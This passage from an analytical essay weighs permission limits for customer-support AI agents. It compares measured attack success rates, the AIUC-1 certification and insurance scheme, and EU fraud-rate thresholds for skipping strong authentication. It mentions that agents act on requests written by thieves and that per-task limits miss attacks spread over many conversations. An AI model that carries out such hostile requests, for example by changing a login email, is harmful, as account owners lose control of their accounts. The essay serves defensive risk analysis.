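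On the hardest of four tests, these limits cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On the other three, the rate was at most 1.4%. A rate of 16.5% is still far too high for login changes. Like PAuth and CaMeL, the system trusts the user's request, even if a thief wrote it.

Du and colleagues also count actions within a single task, so their limits would miss a thief who changes one address in each of 10,000 conversations. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and identified the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main remaining gaps.

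Hagverdiyev's experiment with broad and narrow permissions gives some support for narrow ones. Neither that experiment nor *RATION* measured how many real customers gave up or waited for an employee. If an agent lost no more to thieves with broad permissions than with narrow ones, and helped many more locked-out owners, people who favor narrow permissions would have good reason to reconsider.

### Thresholds that already exist

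A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No public safety case appears to set a maximum failure rate for a support agent's privileges, although agents can be certified and insured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup founded to insure agents, runs a certification scheme called AIUC-1. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained the certificate after 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

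If the tests were spread evenly and the agents had passed all of them, each category would have about 417 trials without a failure. The failure rate in a category could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 70 failures in 10,000 trials. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, doesn't report how many tests the agents failed or what result would have disqualified the company from certification.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools the audit covers. A shop that gives a certified agent a new tool for changing email addresses may therefore have no evidence about that tool. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their income from the companies they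 rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss.

Insurance could eventually put a price on these risks. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can require companies to take certain steps before certifying them. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the first policy linked to the certificate covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Published premiums would be useful evidence of how likely insurers think a loss is. An insurer that charged $10,000 a year to cover a possible loss of $1 million would presumably believe that the yearly chance of that loss was below 1%.

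AIUC asks regulators to avoid universal numerical thresholds and let each institution decide what risk to accept. It makes this request in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The request is reasonable insofar as the number of attacks and the harm from each differ between companies, but it also suits AIUC commercially, because AIUC sells individual assessments.

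The submission does list most of what an institution would need for its own calculation, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the records it can reach, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent when its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. It also wants institutions to classify incidents and near misses in the same way and record how long each took to detect. If institutions published those records, outsiders could estimate *d* from real cases.

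European payment law has a much more exact rule, although it was not written for AI agents. Payment companies normally have to apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK version of the relevant chapter, a company may skip this for an online payment that looks low-risk, but only while its measured fraud rate stays below a limit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets stricter limits for larger payments:

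| Payment of up to | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption isn't available above €500, even to a company with a good fraud record. The company calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90 days, and auditors review the figures. The company must tell the regulator immediately if the rate exceeds the limit, and it loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It can use the exemption again only after a quarter at or below the limit. The exemption is a working example of a privilege that a company earns by meeting a numerical limit and can lose through a set procedure.

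The rate in this rule is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments, so it differs from an attack success rate. If an agent handles a million honest requests and 10,000 hostile ones, all of equal value, and ten hostile ones succeed, the fraud rate is 0.001%, while the attack success rate is 0.1%. The fraud rate measures the company's current losses. It could stay low for a year because no capable thief had tried, so a similar rule for support agents would also need attack tests.

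The payment rules also treat spending money differently from changing who can receive it later. A customer can keep a list of trusted payees, and the company may skip strong authentication for payments to them. But it must authenticate the customer whenever someone adds to or changes the list, however low its fraud rate. Changing the login email on an account is similar, because whoever controls the new address can approve later changes. A $40 refund is closer to a small card payment, for which the law lets a company with a good record skip the check.
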